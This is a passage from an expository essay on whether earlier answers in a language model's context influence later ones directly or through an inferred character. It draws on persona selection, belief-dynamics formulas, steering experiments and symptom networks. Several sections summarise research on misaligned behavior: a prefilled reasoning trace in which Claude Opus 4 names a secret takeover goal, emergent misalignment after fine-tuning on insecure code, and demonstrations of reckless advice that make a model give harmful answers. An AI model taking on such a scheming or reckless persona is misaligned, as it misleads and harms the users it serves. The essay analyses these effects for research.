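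Simple repetition cannot explain all of Kang's results. If *p* and *q* are the chances of a "yes" to the two questions in first place, the rule makes the answers differ with probability

(1 − r) · (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

This is the same in both orders, but for 13 of Kang's 18 pairs the rate of different answers depended on the order. Copying "yes" more readily than "no" could produce this difference, and so could influence between particular opinions.

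The data are poorly suited to settling this because, for 17 of the 18 pairs, most answers had a probability above 99 percent. When probabilities are this high, a small change in the prompt either has no visible effect or reverses the answer completely.

### Repetition, position and trait

An order effect can arise even when no answer influences another. For example, if a model's ratings drift toward the middle of the scale over a long questionnaire, moving the extraversion items from the beginning to the end would change the extraversion score. To rule out this position bias, an experimenter has to keep the order fixed and change only an earlier answer.

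Sandhan and colleagues rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have chosen option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for every previous item. Normally, the models chose it two or three times in 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rely partly on a personality of their own, and that the other two models rely entirely on the conversation. The experiment shows that earlier answers affect later ones in all these models. But a model can resist copying the letter C for many reasons, including a strong association between each item and its socially desirable answer. Since C is the neutral option for every trait, the experiment also cannot show whether an extraverted answer leads to other extraverted answers.

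Response style, such as a bias toward high ratings, can also make answers correlate. If the bias stays the same throughout a conversation, it is a second common cause of the answers and creates no order effect. If the first few answers set the bias, however, order matters, and the result looks like influence between traits.

Reverse-scored items can separate these possibilities. Suppose an experimenter changes the first answer, to "Sympathize with others' feelings", from inaccurate to accurate and leaves everything else the same. The explanations predict different changes in the later ratings:

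| Explanation | "Am interested in people" | "Insult people" | "Like order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | No change | No change | No change |
| Repeating the rating | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Influence within agreeableness | Higher | Lower | Little change |

The direction of an order effect can also help distinguish repeated ratings from influence between related answers. On a scale with equal numbers of regular and reverse-scored items, repeating the same rating pulls the trait score toward the middle, while influence between related answers pushes it toward one end. So when grouping the items by trait changes a model's scores, the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

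Even the pattern in the last row could arise indirectly, if the first answer implies a kind character that then determines the later ratings.

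## The rival explanation: the model infers a character from its context

A blunt first answer can lead to blunt later ones even if the answers are not directly connected. The model may infer from the first answer what sort of speaker is talking, then answer later questions as that speaker would. Readers of novels reason this way. If a character is rude to a waiter, they expect that character to be rude to a taxi driver too, although the first scene did not cause the second.

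### Earlier text as evidence about the speaker

In pre-training, a language model may have to predict the next post in a forum argument, which is easier with some representation of who is arguing and how they usually behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models therefore learn to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the general idea to Jacob Andreas, Murray Shanahan and others, who had discussed it since 2022.

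Marks and colleagues mainly use this idea to predict the effects of training. They ask what sort of character would give each reply in the training data, and expect training on that reply to make the Assistant more like that character. The same reasoning applies to text in the context, which doesn't change the weights. In one of their examples, someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with part of a sentence about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. The inserted words implied a scheming AI, and the model continued the text as such a character would.

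In symbols, with *c* standing for the possible characters, the account is

P(next reply | context) = Σ_c P(next reply | c) · P(c | context)

Apart from the current question, the context affects the next reply only by changing how probable each character is. This is local independence with the character in place of the trait.

For the chatbot that judges poems, imagine two possible characters. A harsh critic is blunt 90 percent of the time and a kind reader 10 percent. Before the first reply, the probability of the critic is 10 percent. Bayes' rule gives the rest:

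| Blunt replies so far | Probability of the critic | Chance that the next reply is blunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |

Blunt replies are nine times as common from critics as from kind readers, so each one multiplies by nine the odds that the character is a critic. This makes the next reply more likely to be blunt, as in a network, but the formula has no term for the influence of one reply on another.

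Some behavior does not seem to come from any character. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, began its answer by calling it incorrect, and reversed itself in the next sentence. Their best guess is that the model was trying to play a character but had contradictory information about it, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. Almost any lapse can be explained this way, as a badly played character, so the account needs quantitative predictions to be testable.

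### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived such a prediction. They consider a target persona *c* and its complement *c′*, which covers every other way of answering. Bayes' rule says that the odds of *c* after reading a context *x* are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

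log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting point, a constant they call *b*. The second is the evidence in the context. If the context contains N examples of behavior that fits the persona, and each is equally strong evidence, this term grows in proportion to N, as it did for the critic.

Earlier measurements had shown that language models learn more slowly than this from long contexts. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the contribution of the *n*-th example shrink as A · n^(−α). Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

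A/(1 − α) · N^(1−α) = γ · N^(1−α)

where γ is shorthand for the constant in front.

They derive the effect of steering from the assumption that the log-odds of a persona depend linearly on the model's internal activations *v*. If *d* is the persona's direction, the log-odds are d · v plus a constant. Steering replaces *v* with v + m · d, which adds m · ‖d‖², whatever the context says. Because a direction estimated from data is never exactly right, they replace ‖d‖² with a constant *a* that they fit to the results. The complete model is

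log-odds of the persona = b + a · m + γ · N^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)). In this model, steering changes the prior and examples add evidence.

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model gives a persona-like answer 2 percent of the time without examples, 12 percent after 4 examples, 50 percent after 16 and 98 percent after 64. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50 percent from 16 to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

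Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that models rarely adopt by default: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", followed by a statement such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". The context contained 0 to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, formatted as earlier conversation turns. The researchers then asked about another statement and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They combined 25 example counts with 33 steering strengths and averaged each combination over 100 random sequences.

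The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half. A model that always answered "Yes" would match the persona only half the time, so the design avoids the problem of repeated ratings found in many questionnaire studies.

The researchers fitted the four constants for each persona with some steering strengths left out, then predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between predictions and results, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted how many examples each model needed before the persona's answers became more likely than the alternative, with correlations of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern but needed only a few examples.

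The formula could explain why Frising and Balcells found that steering stopped working once the prompt described an extraverted person. If the description alone brings the log-odds to 6, the probability of an extraverted answer is 99.8 percent. Steering that subtracts 2 from the log-odds lowers this probability only to 98 percent, although it would lower a probability of 50 percent to 12 percent. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that steering made little difference after many examples. The formula applies only within a limited range, however, because very strong steering pushed the answers toward 50 percent regardless of the examples. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

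A correlation of 0.98 on held-out data is impressive, but that data came from the same personas and statements as the rest. The results show that behavior changes smoothly and additively with examples and steering. A harder test of an inferred character would be whether constants fitted to one kind of behavior also predict another, which these results do not show.

The formula also works where no character is involved. In another experiment, the model labeled the sentiment of financial news, given examples that switched the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula predicted how readily the model adopted the switched labels, with a correlation of 0.96. In this case the model infers a rule for labeling. The persona examples could similarly have taught it a rule such as "give the answer that an assistant normally would not".

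### The same curve from a network

In the network model with thresholds, a component with N active neighbors, each with a connection of weight *w*, is active with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b_i − w · N))

where b_i is the component's threshold. The log-odds are therefore −b_i + w · N. Without the discount for long contexts (α = 0) and without steering, the formula for inference gives b + γ · N. The two expressions are identical if the prior log-odds equal minus the threshold and the evidence from one example equals the weight of one connection. For the harsh critic, that weight would be the logarithm of nine, about 2.2.

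The discount changes the curve's shape somewhat. The table uses the earlier invented values and a network with a threshold of 4 and weights of 0.25, so that both curves cross 50 percent at 16.

| Examples or active neighbors | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with α = 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Network with equal weights | 2% | 5% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

A network can match the upper row exactly if each additional neighbor counts for less than the one before. With these values, the first would add 1 to the log-odds, the second 0.41 and the sixteenth 0.13. Network theorists would have to explain why connections weaken this way. But the discount does not follow from Bayes' rule either, since Bigelow and colleagues added it to fit earlier measurements.

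Steering does not distinguish the accounts any better. In a network, steering is part of the external field and adds a constant to the log-odds of each component it affects, as the term a · m does in the Bayesian formula. A logistic network would therefore also produce the additive effect of examples and steering, which is the Bayesian formula's most distinctive prediction.

The top of the curve might better distinguish the two explanations. If the model infers a critic who is blunt 90 percent of the time, its share of blunt replies should never exceed 90 percent, however many blunt replies came before. In a logistic network with equal weights, that share keeps approaching 100 percent. Bigelow and colleagues could not have seen this difference, because they deliberately chose tasks on which they expected models to reach nearly 100 percent.

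### Forced text is also evidence

Forcing one answer and observing whether the others change was meant to distinguish a network from a latent trait. This test is less straightforward in a language model, because the text an experimenter inserts also gives the model information about the speaker.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model trained on records of the expert's games learns to predict what happens. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. Then the model plays in the expert's place, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats this choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is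 one half.

If θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the choice, the mistake is to use P(θ | a) instead of P(θ | do(a)). The notation do(a) comes from causal inference and means that something outside the usual process set the value of *a*. An expert's choice reveals where the prize is because it depends on the location, but a random choice doesn't, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion and show that sequence models, including language models, are prone to it whenever their training data contain a hidden cause like the expert's knowledge.

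A writer's character is such a hidden cause. In the text that models learn from, a rude sentence is evidence that the writer is rude. If an experimenter inserts a rude sentence into a chatbot's earlier reply, a model that conditions on its context likewise infers that the writer is rude. In the three-item example, after an experimenter forces item 1, a person with a fixed trait says "yes" to item 2 half the time. A model that infers the trait from its context says "yes" 81 percent of the time, the same rate as the causal network.

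The same thing happens when nobody inserts anything. The chatbot from the first table gives a blunt first reply 18 percent of the time by chance, and a blunt first reply makes further blunt replies more likely. In the long run, one conversation in ten settles on the harsh critic and the other nine on the kind reader, although all started identically. A network with strong connections would also make conversations drift apart like this.

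The critic differs from the prize, however, because the prize is in one box whatever the model predicts, whereas nothing outside the conversation determines who the chatbot is. If the model infers from an accidental rude remark that the chatbot is rude, and continues accordingly, the inference becomes correct.

In a human-written text, character comes first and causes all the sentences, whereas in a conversation with a chatbot, the model computes something like a character from the earlier text before producing the next reply. The inferred character therefore comes between earlier and later behavior in the causal order. By Borsboom's definition, the two behaviors are causally connected, since changing the first would change the probability of the second. The two accounts still disagree about whether earlier behavior also has an influence that does not pass through the inferred character.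 To find out, an experimenter would have to block the inferred character while leaving the earlier reply in place.

Kang's experiment with pairs of survey questions has the same ambiguity, since the inserted answer may have had its effect by implying a respondent with certain opinions.

Marks and colleagues cite work by Runjin Chen and colleagues that comes closer to showing the intermediate step. Chen's group found directions in the internal activations for characteristics such as "evil" and sycophancy. Examples of a characteristic in the context moved the activations along its direction, and steering the activations along that direction produced the behavior. Both steps therefore occur, but the examples could also affect the behavior in other ways.

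Models may also treat inserted text differently from their own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognize and react to their own generations. In one experiment, the model was told there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply, and was asked to judge whether they had. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models a similar question about their earlier replies in a conversation. If a model recognizes inserted text as foreign and discounts it, that text will have less effect than the model's own words would. A small effect would then be poor evidence against either account. Experimenters can reduce this problem by inserting replies that the same model wrote in another run.

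### Answers to nonsensical questions

A model that infers a character from its context should be able to connect otherwise unrelated behaviors, as long as they depend on who is speaking. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* tested this with nonsensical but harmless questions with only two possible answers. The contexts for different personas contained the same questions and differed only in the answers. Models picked up information about the persona from these answers and acted on it when they later answered safety-related questions.

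A network could produce this result only if each nonsensical answer had its own connection to the later behavior. This is possible, since a language model's weights can store a huge number of associations, but nobody would have reason to expect these connections in advance. The inference account requires only that the answers be slightly more common for one kind of speaker than for another, because many small pieces of evidence add up.

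The study also compared the model's internal activations with a direction for the persona. In later layers, the activations mostly moved as the behavior suggested they would. In earlier layers, answers from a well-behaved persona often moved the activations further along the persona direction in both versions, a result the researchers could not interpret. The behavioral result therefore favors inference, but the internal evidence for a single persona variable is mixed.

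### Bad advice and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes and found that the models also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. This spread from a narrow bad behavior to bad conduct on unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley's group presented the same code as material for a security course.

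The persona selection model explains both results. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious or at least careless, and such a person is more likely to give other harmful advice. Someone who writes the same code for a course is only doing what the teacher asked. A network theory needs an extra assumption to explain why the request matters, because the behavior is the same in both cases.

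Nikita Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the context can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) then asked whether the effect came from the harmful text itself or from the way the prompt presented it.

Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, presented either as demonstrations or as documents. The demonstrations showed the advice as responses to earlier prompts, followed by a new prompt and an empty space for the next response. The documents contained the same advice, word for word, as excerpts to consult. The model then answered 64 questions on many topics, and another model judged whether each answer was coherent and harmful. The researchers repeated this with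 ten different sets of advice for finance and ten for extreme sports.

After financial demonstrations, 30.6 percent of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.6 percent after documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. Presenting the advice as something to continue added 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points. The gap was nearly as large for the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, physical risk, health or crime. For example, one user felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model told them to cut off all contact with friends and family at home, but after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

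A further experiment presented one set of financial advice in more ways:

| Presentation of the same advice | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
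| Documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The first three rows fit the inference account well. Quoting a reckless adviser reveals little about the person who quotes, and labeling an answer as a bad example suggests a sensible speaker. The last row is harder for network theory to explain, because it has the highest rate of harmful answers even though the context contains no reckless reply by the model, and so no active component that could have spread. A description of a misaligned persona without examples had much the same effect, with 68.8 percent harmful answers in the financial experiment.

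A network theorist can reply that situations change connection strengths. People's behaviors may reinforce each other in one setting and not in another, as when one joke leads to the next at a party but not at a funeral. Replacing the weight w_ij with w_ij(s), where *s* is the situation, would allow strong connections after demonstrations and almost none after documents. The request to continue would be part of the external field. This revision is consistent with the results, but it needs a new set of weights for each new presentation, and the theory does not predict them. The inference account at least predicts that a document should have less effect than a demonstration.

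This explanation has a smaller advantage for the log of an assistant's responses. If the model infers a character from earlier replies, a log of reckless replies should lead it to infer a reckless character, but only 3.9 percent of its answers after the log were harmful. Liu and colleagues also placed the advice in real earlier turns of a conversation, which is the closest of these tests to ordinary chatbot use. Without a request to continue, Gemini then gave harmful answers to at most 4.8 percent of a new set of questions, compared with more than 50 percent after demonstrations. Reckless earlier replies alone had little effect on answers to unrelated questions, which is a problem for both accounts.

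A simpler explanation is that the model infers a task. Demonstrations with an empty space at the end look like an exercise in continuing a pattern, and an explicit request to continue makes the task certain. The model may then continue the reckless pattern because that seems to be what the user wants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict their results. When they asked the model to continue safe advice in the same way, it gave no harmful answers.

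When asked to continue, Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers 35.2 percent of the time if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier replies, but only 1.0 percent if a software tool had returned it. This would be expected if the model's own replies are better evidence about its character than a tool's output. Gemini's rates were much closer, at 52.4 and 44.8 percent.

The effect is also far from universal. Small tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 found no harmful answers after either demonstrations or documents. In Gemini, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 40 percent with two to eight financial demonstrations to 7.8 percent with 64. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts that the rate will rise with more examples, as does a network whose weights are all positive. Refusals became more common in the longer contexts, so large amounts of bad advice may have triggered a separate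 safety response. However, the decline comes from a single set of examples, whose content may have mattered as well as its length.

### How unified the bad character is

If an inferred character causes the broad misconduct, changing the model's internal representation of that character should change the misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives evidence of this for fine-tuning. It found a small group of directions that existed in the model before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misconduct from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misconduct in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

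The corresponding experiment with examples in the context failed. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Liu and colleagues found a direction that distinguished requests to continue harmful advice from the other conditions. Steering against it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 20.3 percent to between 12.5 and 18.8 percent, but steering along random directions gave rates between 6 and 22 percent. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the direction causes the harmful answers.

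A single bad character may be too simple an explanation even for the effects of fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they gave the model an evil persona through a prompt instead, distance made no difference. They conclude that fine-tuning does something fundamentally different from switching to another persona. A gradual spread to similar situations better fits a network in which neighboring behaviors have the strongest connections, although a character could also be reckless mainly in certain areas.

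Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as well-behaved AI systems. An inferred character could still explain the second group, since it could be a hypocrite or someone who gives bad advice in good faith. But if behavior and self-description can differ this easily, we can't reliably predict what a model will do next from knowing that it has a "bad character".

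### Predicting a person from one questionnaire

Models can also make inferences about a speaker when no bad behavior is involved. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested how well models could use a few of a real person's questionnaire answers to infer the rest. The data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five. Together the questionnaires contained 114 items and measured 16 characteristics.

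The prompt contained one student's answers to one of seven questionnaires and asked the model to respond as that person. The model then answered items from the other six, each in a separate request. The researchers repeated this for every student, starting from each questionnaire in turn. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, half with post-training and half without.

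Hsu and colleagues correlated each model's predicted scores with the students' real scores on the starting questionnaire, then compared these correlations with the ones in the human data. Larger models reproduced the human pattern better but also exaggerated it. The slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 0.52 for the smallest post-trained Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. With a slope of 1.5, a difference of 0.2 between two human correlations typically becomes a difference of 0.3 between the model's. A model might thus predict that lonely people are more uniformly dissatisfied with their lives than they really are.

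Measurement error lowers the correlations between people's scores, so a model that left out this error would produce higher correlations. Even after a correction for it, the slopes for the models with at least 7 billion parameters were between 1.19 and 1.39.

Part of the remaining exaggeration probably comes from using the model's most likely answer. Suppose loneliness and life satisfaction correlate at −0.4, and a model is given only a person's loneliness score. The lonelier the person, the lower the model's prediction of life satisfaction, so across people the predictions correlate with loneliness at −1. The predictions leave out the differences in life satisfaction that loneliness cannot predict, and correcting for measurement error does not restore them. Any good predictor would exaggerate correlations in this way, whether it first inferred a character or used separate connections between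 items.

Hsu and colleagues also looked for the human pattern in the models' activations. For each of the 16 characteristics, they gave the model an invented set of answers that were as high as possible on that characteristic and random on the others, and then a set that was as low as possible. They used the difference in average activations as the direction for that characteristic. If two characteristics correlate in people, one might expect their directions to be similar.

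The similarities between directions correlated with the human correlations at 0.66 in Qwen 14B, 0.42 in Qwen 7B and 0.37 in Llama 8B, all with post-training. The correlation was at most 0.14 in all seven models without post-training. Across the 14 models, those whose directions matched the human pattern better also tended to exaggerate the correlations more (r = 0.68).

One would expect this arrangement if a model represented a person as a position in a space of characteristics and derived each answer from that position. But overlapping directions could equally let characteristics influence each other, since steering along one direction would also raise the characteristics whose directions overlap with it. In an exploratory test on Llama 8B, steering along one characteristic's direction changed answers about the others in a pattern that weakly resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28).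 A second run with directions from another method gave r = 0.14, which could be chance.

The researchers warn that none of this shows that the directions mediate the answers, meaning that information about a person affects the answers through them. One of their results makes it unlikely that this always happens. Qwen 14B without post-training exaggerated the human correlations (a slope of 1.28), although its directions hardly matched the human pattern (0.13).

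## An experiment on symptom networks inside language models

The questionnaire and bad-advice experiments show that text in the context affects later answers, but they were not designed to test a network theory. Lee and colleagues, including Borsboom, designed an experiment to test Borsboom's network theory of mental disorders. They looked for twelve symptoms of depression and mania in twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They raised one symptom by steering, checked whether others rose too, then stopped steering and checked whether the symptoms faded.

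The researchers restate the theory in computational terms, with each round's symptoms determining the next round's through fixed causal rules. They count a pattern in a language model as a symptom if it is distinct and dysfunctional, causes problems, and appears across different contexts. They do not claim that language models suffer or feel anything.

### Twelve features for symptoms

The researchers started from recognized symptoms of depression and mania. They left out those that cannot apply to a program, such as disturbed sleep, those that are normal for one, such as apathy, and those that are not thoughts, such as slowed movement. Six pairs of opposites remained:

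| Dimension | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Self-view | Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Bias | Negativity | Positivity |
| Morality | Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk | Avoiding risk | Seeking risk |
| Aggression | Self-harm | Hostility |

To find these symptoms in a model's internal activations, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary one learns its features without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means, and there may be none for guilt. Lee and colleagues therefore added labels. If *x* stands for the internal activations for a sentence, averaged over its tokens, the autoencoder computes

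z = ReLU(x · W)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* as z · U. The list *z* is twice as long as *x*, and each entry is the score of one feature.

Training simultaneously reduces the error in rebuilding *x*, a penalty on high scores that keeps most of them at zero, and a classification error that ties twelve of the features to the twelve symptoms. For example, the guilt score should be high when a sentence expresses guilt and zero otherwise.

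Row *j* of U is the direction for symptom *j*. To steer a model, the researchers added this direction to its activations, at a strength set relative to their length. They measured and steered at four depths in each model.

For each symptom, several language models wrote training sentences that expressed, acknowledged, analyzed or denied it. Only the first two types counted as examples of the symptom, so a guilt feature had to activate on "I feel terrible about what I did" but not on "I have nothing to feel guilty about". GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the labels.

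The features identified their symptoms well. The F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was between 0.83 and 1.00 for every symptom at every depth. But a sentence could have several labels. "I ruined everything because I'm useless" expresses both guilt and low self-esteem, so the scores for both symptoms can rise even if neither thought led to the other.

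### Thirty questions and fifty rounds

The models answered 30 questions in each round, five for each pair of symptoms. For mood, two questions asked whether the model was generally depressed or generally manic, and the others asked about its emotional state, energy and motivation. The prompt told the model that it was an AI agent "capable of subjective experience" and asked for one-sentence answers beginning with "I".

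Each question was sent as a separate request. The context contained the other 29 questions in random order, with the model's answers from the previous round and no other answers. A model therefore could not repeat its last answer to the same question, but it could still borrow from related ones, such as its answer about motivation when asked about energy.

To raise depressed mood, the researchers steered the model only while it answered four questions: the direct one about depression and those about emotional state, energy and motivation. It answered the other 26 without steering, so steering could affect those answers only through the text in the context. The researchers steered in rounds 1 to 25, then let the model continue without steering until round 50. They repeated this procedure to get ten runs for each of the twelve symptoms.

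Before round 1, the model answered only the four steered questions in three warm-up rounds. In round 1, the context therefore contained at most four earlier answers, all steered. The researchers describe this as a way to create favorable conditions for spread.

Steering on one symptom also raised the scores of related ones, and these symptoms persisted after the steering stopped. The weights never changed and each request contained only the previous round, so the symptoms can only have carried over through the answers. The symptoms formed two clusters. The researchers estimated a causal graph from the scores, and some of its links formed cycles, in which one symptom raises another in the next round and the second then raises the first. Larger models had more and stronger links.

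This is better evidence of influence than correlations between people's symptoms, because the researchers intervened. At least some of these symptoms are causally connected under Borsboom's definition.

The amount of spread in the first 25 rounds is somewhat uncertain. To score a symptom in each round, the researchers took its highest score among the five answers on each of six dimensions and added up the results. Four of the five answers were steered, so if steering toward depressed mood also makes those answers sound guilty, the guilt score rises before any answer has influenced another. The scores from rounds 26 to 50 do not have this problem.

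The comparison between model sizes has weaknesses too. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model and symptom, looking for the largest effect that left the text readable, so they may have steered some models more strongly than others. Scores also varied more in the larger models, which makes links between scores easier to detect.

### One feature and many behaviors

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the features affect decisions as well as self-descriptions. In a counseling conversation, one model described a personal problem and a steered model chose to help, apologize, avoid the subject, tell a white lie or criticize. In a game, two models collected coconuts and could invest, raid each other or do nothing. Each gained one coconut if both invested and lost two if both raided.

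Steering on a single symptom made helpful and cooperative decisions less common and aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant decisions more common. Guilt and depressed mood had similar effects, while positivity had somewhat opposite effects.

Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the symptoms cause problems beyond making the model's text gloomy. A trait theorist could reply that features this broad act like latent traits. The steering also stayed on throughout these decisions, so the experiment does not show that one behavior leads to another.

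### Could a single depressed speaker produce the same results?

The rival account is that the model infers from the 29 answers what sort of person is speaking, and that no symptom directly affects another. Suppose there are only two possible speakers, a depressed one who gives a gloomy answer to any question 80 percent of the time and an ordinary one who does so 10 percent of the time. At the start, the probability that the speaker is depressed is 1 percent.

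Each gloomy answer multiplies the odds of the depressed speaker by eight. After the four steered answers of the last warm-up round, the probability of this speaker is 98 percent, so each unsteered answer in round 1 has a 78 percent chance of being gloomy. By round 2, about 24 of the 30 answers in the history are gloomy, and the depressed speaker is practically certain.

After the steering stops, about 23 of the 29 visible answers are still gloomy in a typical round. The ordinary speaker would become more probable again only if fewer than 14 were gloomy, which has a chance of about 3 in 100,000 per round. A single inferred speaker would therefore make symptoms spread immediately and last until round 50. Adding a manic speaker as a third possibility would produce the second cluster.

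The warm-up is essential in this example. If the first round had shown the four steered answers with 25 ordinary ones, the ordinary speaker would have stayed far more probable and the gloom would not have spread.

Two of the study's authors, Kyuri Park and Borsboom, have since helped to show how a shared state can keep symptoms going in people. Park, Borsboom and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Context, Fast Symptoms*, simulated nine connected symptoms and a slowly changing condition P, such as financial strain, that makes all of them more likely. The symptoms can also affect the condition, for example when a depressed person loses a job. Apart from random fluctuations and sudden events, P changes at the rate

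−κ · (P − P_base) + b · (m̄ − m*)

The first term pulls P back to its usual level. In the second, m̄ is the recent share of active symptoms, m* is a reference level and *b* is the strength of the feedback.

Without feedback, a sudden increase in P raised the average number of active symptoms from 2.5 to 4.7, but the average then fell back to 2.6. When *b* was about 0.9 or more, simulations that started with all symptoms active no longer ended at the same level as those that started with none. The connections between symptoms were the same in every case, so the lasting difference came from the feedback through P.

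An inferred speaker is like P with strong feedback, because the model infers the speaker again in every round from the symptoms in its last answers. In Park and colleagues' simulation, the symptoms also influenced each other directly, but in the calculation with the depressed speaker, they persisted without doing so.

### What the causal graph assumes

Lee and colleagues estimated their graph with J-PCMCI+, a method from *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023). Roughly, it tests whether one symptom's score still helps to predict another's in the next round when other relevant scores are held fixed, and removes the link if it does not. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamplings of their runs and kept the links that appeared in at least 70 percent of them. They used only the 25 rounds with steering, so the graph does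 not directly show how symptoms persisted afterwards.

They also had to assume that no hidden variable within the system influences several symptoms at once, an assumption they call strong and often hard to justify. J-PCMCI+ can correct for some hidden influences. In Günther and colleagues' river example, these include the altitude of a river's catchment, which stays constant over time, and large-scale weather, which is the same for all the rivers at any moment. But hidden variables within the system "cannot be handled with this method". An inferred speaker would be such a variable, because it can change from round to round and differ between runs.

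If the model infers the speaker entirely from the twelve symptoms in the last round, an arrow from guilt to low self-esteem is correct but incomplete. A guilty answer makes a self-critical one more likely by changing what the model infers about the speaker. The graph has no node for the speaker, so this indirect effect looks the same as a direct connection.

The arrow may also be false. Something the twelve scores don't capture, such as a weary tone in the text, may affect both the guilt score in one round and the self-esteem score in the next. Suppose every score has a correlation of 0.7 with this tone, and the tone has a correlation of 0.9 between successive rounds. Even if neither guilt nor low self-esteem affects the other, guilt then has a correlation of 0.29 with low self-esteem in the next round when current low self-esteem is held fixed. Holding all eleven other current scores fixed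 reduces the correlation to 0.06. The study had 2,880 pairs of successive rounds for each model, so even a correlation of 0.06 would be about three times the sampling error.

Park and colleagues found the same problem in simulated people. When the slow condition differed between people and the analysis left it out, the estimated connections between symptoms became stronger overall, and some symptoms appeared connected when they were not.

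Other methods allow for hidden common causes. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) introduced one of them, LPCMCI. However, Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, found that LPCMCI had the most trouble with influences that take effect after a delay. All the links between symptoms in this experiment are delayed, because each answer was produced without access to the others from the same round.

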